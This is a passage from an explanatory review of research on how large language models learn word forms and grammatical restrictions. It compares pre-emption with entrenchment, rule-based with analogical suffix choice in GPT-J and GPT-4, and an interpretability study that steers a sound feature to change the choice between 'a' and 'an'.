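Reda and colleagues tested models on more than 600,000 Arabic items, including words absent from a corpus of about ten million words. They report that inflection remains difficult even for strong models, especially for unseen and rare forms and for words with attached pronouns or prepositions.

### Learning from what nobody says

Some linguists think children stop saying "goed" because they keep hearing "went" where "goed" would fit, and so infer that people don't say "goed". They call this pre-emption. Unlike blocking, it works gradually, as in the competition account of children's errors. A rival idea, entrenchment, is that every use of a verb counts against forms the learner has not heard, so "going" and "goes" also count against "goed".

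A learner that lacked both would have thousands of verbs in -ed as evidence for "goed" and no evidence against it. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn in this way, using adjectives instead of verbs. English speakers say "the sleeping cat" and "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", and they treat "afraid" and "ashamed" similarly. The meanings of these words don't clearly explain the restriction. In 2011, Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg found that people partly extend it to invented adjectives of the same shape.

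Bonial and colleagues gave models 40 adjectives like "asleep", each paired with a near-synonym like "sleeping", and then replaced both with invented words such as "asneld" and "blelming". The table shows the percentage of cases in which people and three of the models put each kind of adjective before the noun.

| | "asleep" | "sleeping" | "asneld" | "blelming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Boyd and Goldberg) | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
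| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5 | 97.5 | 80 | 85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5 | 97.5 | 70 | 57.5 |

With real words, GPT-5.4 avoided phrases like "the asleep cat" about as much as people do. With invented words, it no longer did so, and it slightly preferred phrases like "the asneld cat". That preference amounts to four items out of 40 and could be chance, but it is far from the 26-point gap in the opposite direction that people showed. The comparison isn't exact, because people produced sentences while the models chose between two.

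The models recognised what kind of word "asneld" was. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to sort the invented adjectives into restricted and ordinary ones, it got 39 out of 40 right. It could state the pattern when asked but did not follow it when choosing a sentence. Asking a model about grammar can therefore give a very different result from having it use the word.

The failure was milder where the restriction depends on meaning. English speakers say "sold her sister the document" but not "transported her sister the document". When context showed what an invented verb meant, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini were less likely to use this pattern for verbs of carrying than for verbs of giving, though for GPT-5.4 the difference was only five items out of 40. The other models showed little or no difference. These results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

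Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, had reached the opposite conclusion about real verbs. They measured how much less probability 14 models gave to sentences like "She donated the library the books" than to the usual "She donated the books to the library". For one mid-sized model, LLaMA-2 7B, the difference correlated at 0.79 with people's judgments of 80 verbs. It was also much larger for verbs with one clear rival pattern (2.36 bits per word) than for equally frequent verbs without one (0.91), which favours pre-emption over entrenchment. When they trained models further on text in which the rival pattern was more or less common, the difference shifted as pre-emption predicts.

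Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) object to that measure in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. Adding examples of "donated the books to the library" makes that sentence more probable, so the difference between the two sentences grows even if the model finds the odd one exactly as likely as before. This is a strong objection to the further-training experiment. It is a weaker objection to the match with people, who also judged these verbs by choosing between two sentences.

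Wang and colleagues trained their own models on 26 million words of conversation between children and adults. To test whether sentences like "she made me laugh" make "Tommy laughed Mary" less probable, they removed all such sentences with "laugh" from one copy of the text, and the same number of other sentences with "laugh" from another. If pre-emption works this way, the model trained on the first copy should give "Tommy laughed Mary" a higher probability, since it never saw "laugh" in the rival pattern. For most of the six verbs tested, it gave the error a lower probability. The researchers think the models treated the two patterns as related, because verbs like "boil" occur in both ("boil the water", "make the water boil"). Removing the rival pattern for every verb at once had the expected effect, but only weakly. Some of the removals were tiny, since only 99 sentences of this type contained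 "laugh" and only 15 contained "smile".

These experiments concern the arrangement of words, so their results may not carry over to "goed". Wang and colleagues reduced verbs to their base forms before the main training, so their models were never trained on "went". They suggest that models may lack pre-emption partly because "goed" is not among their tokens, although a model whose vocabulary contains pieces of words can still form it from "go" and "ed".

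Ordinary training also gives a model more direct evidence about word forms than about sentence patterns. Each time the text has "went" after "she", training raises the probability of "went" there and lowers that of the alternatives, including the "go" that would begin "goed". A model can therefore learn not to produce "goed" without using the absence of "goed" as evidence. This helps much less with an irregular verb that the model has seen only a few times, and not at all with a new verb that resembles irregular ones. For those verbs, a model like the ones that Bonial and colleagues tested may have little to stop it from adding the regular ending.

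## Whether a large language model forms new words by rule or by analogy

Someone who needs a noun for the invented adjective "tegornable" will almost certainly say "tegornability". A rule that adds -ity after -able predicts this form, and so does analogy with "availability" and thousands of similar words. The same is true of "wugs" as the plural of the invented noun "wug". When all the familiar examples behave alike, a model that reliably produces the expected form may be using either a rule or analogy. Many studies of large language models have nonetheless looked for rules in patterns with few exceptions, such as subject-verb agreement. Hofmann and colleagues, in a 2024 preprint published in *PNAS* in 2025, looked for words on which rules and analogy predict different forms.

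### GPT-J and 200 invented adjectives

English has two common endings that turn adjectives into nouns for qualities, -ity as in "sensitivity" and -ness as in "selfishness". Adjectives in -ish take -ness and those in -able mostly take -ity, but among adjectives in -ive and -ous, some take -ity and others take -ness. Adding these endings is word formation rather than inflection, because "selfishness" is a new word and not a form of "selfish".

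Hofmann and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with about six billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each noun occurred in it. They trained the Minimal Generalization Learner and the Generalized Context Model on the adjectives of these four kinds in the Pile and the nouns formed from them. They ran each program in two versions, one that counted types and one that counted tokens.

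They then generated 50 invented adjectives for each ending and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in the Pile. They took the noun to which GPT-J gave the higher probability as its choice, and repeated the test with 12 prompts. The table shows how many real nouns of each kind the Pile contains and the percentage of invented adjectives for which each program chose the same ending as GPT-J.

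| Adjectives in | Nouns in -ity | Nouns in -ness | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The four programs tie on adjectives ending in -able and -ish because they all always chose -ity after -able and -ness after -ish. GPT-J used -ity instead of -ness after -ish only twice, in "turgeishity" and "prienishity", both under the same prompt. For adjectives ending in -ive and -ous, the rule program and the analogy program agreed only 54% of the time, and the analogy program that counts every occurrence matched GPT-J best.

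The rule and analogy programs can produce different nouns from the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule program's most reliable applicable rule adds -ity after "-tive", so both of its versions predict "pepulativity". The analogy program relies on similar words. Adjectives in -lative have 88 nouns in -ity and 27 in -ness, so the version that counts types also predicts -ity. But one of the closest neighbours is "manipulative", which shares its last eight letters with "pepulative", and the Pile has "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. In the version that counts every occurrence, neighbours like this outweigh the rest, so the program predicts "pepulativeness", as GPT-J does.

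Most of the evidence is less clear-cut than this example. On -ive, the winning program's lead over the rule program that counts tokens is 2.6 points, or about one adjective in 50, and isn't statistically significant. Its lead on -ous is significant but is only about two adjectives. The analogy program that counts types did worse than either rule program on both endings, so the results favour analogy only when combined with counting every occurrence. Even the best program disagreed with GPT-J on about three adjectives in ten, compared with about five in ten for random guessing.

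### What frequency can show about rules

GPT-J might use analogy for -ive and -ous but a rule for a uniform ending like -ish, much as the dual-route account separates irregular from regular verbs. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real words. In the strict version of that account, speakers store "selfish" in memory but not "selfishness", because they can always form it by rule, so how often they have met "selfishness" should make no difference.

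GPT-J was tested on 48,995 adjectives from the Pile, with ten different endings. For 89.5% of them, it gave the higher probability to whichever noun formed from the adjective was more frequent in its training text. The figure was 84% even for adjectives in -ive, where the ending is a poor guide to the choice of noun, which suggests that the model has stored many individual nouns.

Next they picked out adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two possible nouns, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred it:

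confidence = log₁₀ P(noun in the Pile) − log₁₀ P(noun not in the Pile)

A confidence of 2 means that GPT-J gives the noun from the Pile 100 times the probability of the competing noun. If a rule produces the nouns, confidence should be the same for nouns that occur at most ten times and those that occur more than 100 times. But GPT-J's confidence was higher for the frequent nouns for all ten endings and with all 12 prompts.

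The gain was smallest for the most uniform endings. Hofmann and colleagues measured how mixed an ending is by its entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of adjectives with a given ending that prefer -ness. Entropy is 0 if they all prefer the same suffix, 0.47 if they divide nine to one, and 1 if they divide evenly. Entropy accounted for 75% of the variation in the gain from frequency. An analogical account explains this well. Every neighbour of an adjective in -ish takes -ness, so remembering the particular noun adds little, but the neighbours of an adjective in -ive are divided, so memory of the noun matters more. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule, and that rule-like behaviour is one end of a continuous scale.

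The evidence for the scale is good, but the model could still have rules. Training raises the probability of "selfishness" each time the word appears in the text, and would do so even if the model also had a rule for adjectives it wasn't trained on. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J stores regular nouns, but it doesn't show how the model forms new ones. The effect counts against the strict dual-route account but not the looser one. People seem to store regular forms too. In *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), Houghton and Kapatsinski cite a 1986 study by Stemberger and MacWhinney as evidence that speakers retrieve common regular forms whole. If storing regular forms meant having no rules, people would have no rules either.

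Direct measurements inside language models also suggest a mixture. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, examined words such as "walk" that serve as both noun and verb. In six models, three of them trained on the Pile like GPT-J, they split the average internal representation of each use into a part belonging to the word, a part shared by all nouns or all verbs, and a remainder specific to that word in that class. In the final layer, the word's own part made up 66% to 85% of the total, the shared part 4% to 8%, and the remainder 10% to 25%. So a model can hold information about individual words as well as about a whole class. The shared part isn't necessarily a rule, and the study didn't have the models form new words.

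A learner can also appear to use abstract classes when it has none. Jian and Manning (2026) found that GPT-2 distinguished verbs like "give" from verbs like "go" about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within each class, and concluded that it learned the abstract classes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated a learner that records each verb separately and has no classes. By the same criteria, it also seemed to learn the classes first in 85% of runs. The test for classes required only a consistent difference, however small, while the test for individual verbs required differences of a fixed size. Houghton and Kapatsinski add that it may not be possible to separate single words from general patterns in a network, because the same connections encode both.

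### The comparison with people

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for each invented adjective, with 11 people judging each word. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the ending that most people chose. It includes GPT-4, a stronger and more recent model than GPT-J.

| Adjectives in | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Analogy, types | Analogy, tokens | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
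|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.3 | 96 |
| -ish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| -ive | 72 | 68 | 76 | 70 | 63.2 | 44 |
| -ous | 56 | 52 | 64 | 52 | 50.3 | 40 |

For every ending, GPT-J matched people worse than all four simple programs, and GPT-4 did worse still on -ive and -ous. The program that matched people best used analogy over types. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to people generalising over types, so that 1,544 occurrences of "manipulativeness" should count no more for them than a handful, whereas every occurrence influences the language models. Consistent with this, the programs that count tokens predicted GPT-4's choices better than those that count types. On -ous, the token-counting programs predicted 76% and 80% of its choices, and the type-counting programs predicted 68% and 64%. On -ive, though, the best program predicted only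 half of GPT-4's choices.

The human answers are a weak basis for comparison on the two endings that matter. Hofmann and colleagues report that agreement among their participants was 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. All 11 participants chose "rebelorousness", but most words had no clear favourite. If 11 people choose at random between two options, they split 6 to 5 in 45% of cases. Many of the answers counted as correct could therefore have been different with another group of speakers, and GPT-4's scores of 22 and 20 out of 50 are within the range that random guessing often gives.

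The participants also tended to prefer -ity after -ous, while the Pile has more nouns in -ousness. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that some speakers treat "-osity" as a single ending. They add that their participants were highly educated, whereas much of the Pile comes from the web, including informal discussion. Either factor would lower the models' scores even if people and models did not differ in their reliance on types or tokens.

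Earlier research supports the view that people count only types, but this is open to question. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) cites a 2025 article titled *Type and token frequency jointly drive learning of morphology*. If people use both type and token frequency, they differ from language models only in degree.

A separate test with real words showed a more stable difference between people and models. People tend to find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they know its parts. Hofmann and colleagues compared 1,005 rare words made of recognisable parts with 1,830 that were not. People rated the first group as more familiar, but GPT-J gave it slightly lower probabilities. They conclude that the models have no mental dictionary in the human sense. But familiarity and probability aren't quite equivalent measures, because training teaches a model to give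 rare words a low probability, however recognisable their parts are. People might also have rated "precancellation" lower if asked how likely it was to appear in a text.

### How far the result extends

GPT-J and GPT-4 are both several generations old, and two models are too few to show that larger ones generalise less like people. Hofmann and colleagues compared probabilities in GPT-J, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4's, so they prompted it to choose a noun instead. GPT-4's training text is not public either, so the simple programs were trained on different text from GPT-4. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the study or repeated it on newer models.

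Choosing a suffix also differs from choosing a past tense. "Pepulativity" and "pepulativeness" are both possible English nouns, and many real adjectives have both forms, whereas adults reject "goed". The evidence for analogy comes from endings that split roughly two to one between -ity and -ness, but about 95% of English verbs take -ed. With a split that uneven, the rule program and the analogy program would agree on most new words, so the experiment could do little to distinguish them.

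Accounts of the study have often gone further than its data. Pierrehumbert, one of its authors, told Ravindran in *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert* that large language models "do not use rules". The University of Oxford's press release, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, stresses the likeness to people, though the language models matched people worse than the simple programs did. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a transformer's fundamental computation as analogical pattern matching and gives "friquishness" as an example. But for words ending in -ish, such as "friquish", rules and analogy predicted GPT-J's choices equally well.

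*Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) tested language models on a different task, inferring what adjective-noun phrases mean. It compared them with a program that judged unfamiliar pairs by analogy to familiar ones. The program did worse on new pairs than the best language model, and the two succeeded and failed on different pairs, which suggests that the language model was not relying on analogy alone. Because this task is very different from choosing a suffix, the result doesn't contradict Hofmann and colleagues, but it is evidence against extending their conclusion to everything a transformer does.

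Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), the first of whom worked on the GPT-J study, go further and reject the choice between rules and analogy as misconceived. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, they hold that human language is a vast network of patterns, each sensitive to similarity, frequency and context, and that a rule is the limiting case of such a pattern. A model that breaks a strict rule may then be behaving as people do. This view fits the continuous scale that Hofmann and colleagues found. It is hard to test on a uniform ending like -ed, however, because an experiment can't distinguish a rule from a limiting case that behaves like one.

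### Changing one feature inside a model

Hofmann and colleagues inferred how GPT-J works from the choices it made. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* instead reports a token-level wug test in which changing one component of a made-up word shifted three small models between "a" and "an". That choice depends on sound, not spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university".

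To find that component, the researchers trained a classifier on each model's numerical representations of about 9,000 tokens. It learned to tell vowel-initial from consonant-initial words using only words whose first letter matches their first sound, such as "apple" and "banana". They then tested it on exceptions like "hour" and "unique". It classified 41 of 41 correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma, so it had found something about sound. The classifier amounts to a single direction, d, in the space of these representations. When the researchers removed that direction, a new classifier could not reliably recover the distinction from what was left.

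For the test with made-up tokens, they removed each token's component along d, leaving z₀, and put back an amount α of their choosing:

z(α) = z₀ + α × d

Raising α from the value typical of consonants to the value typical of vowels, while changing nothing else about the token, produced the shift from "a" to "an".

The models must choose the article before they write the noun, and the researchers found that they predict the noun in advance. In the later layers, a simple mapping from a model's internal state just before the article included the coming word in its top five guesses about 90% of the time. Shifting the sound component of that prediction reversed 84% to 90% of the article choices in the most responsive layers. The method with made-up tokens also worked on similar alternations in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French. But when the researchers asked the English models directly whether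 the made-up noun began with a vowel sound, changing d had only a weak and inconsistent effect.

Changing α left the rest of each token unchanged, so overall resemblance to known words can't explain the shift. The models respond to one property that many words share, as a rule about vowels would require. The researchers say that "rule-like" describes the models' behaviour and that they don't claim to have found a symbolic rule. An analogical learner that compared words only by their first sound would make the same choices, and "a" and "an" have too few exceptions to distinguish such a learner from one that follows a rule.

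Changing a model's training text could show whether it chooses between -ity and -ness by rule or by analogy. Researchers could train one copy on the full text and another on the text without "manipulativeness" and other frequent nouns like it, much as Wang and colleagues removed sentence patterns. If the copy trained on the full text chooses "pepulativeness" because of those nouns, the other copy should choose "pepulativity".
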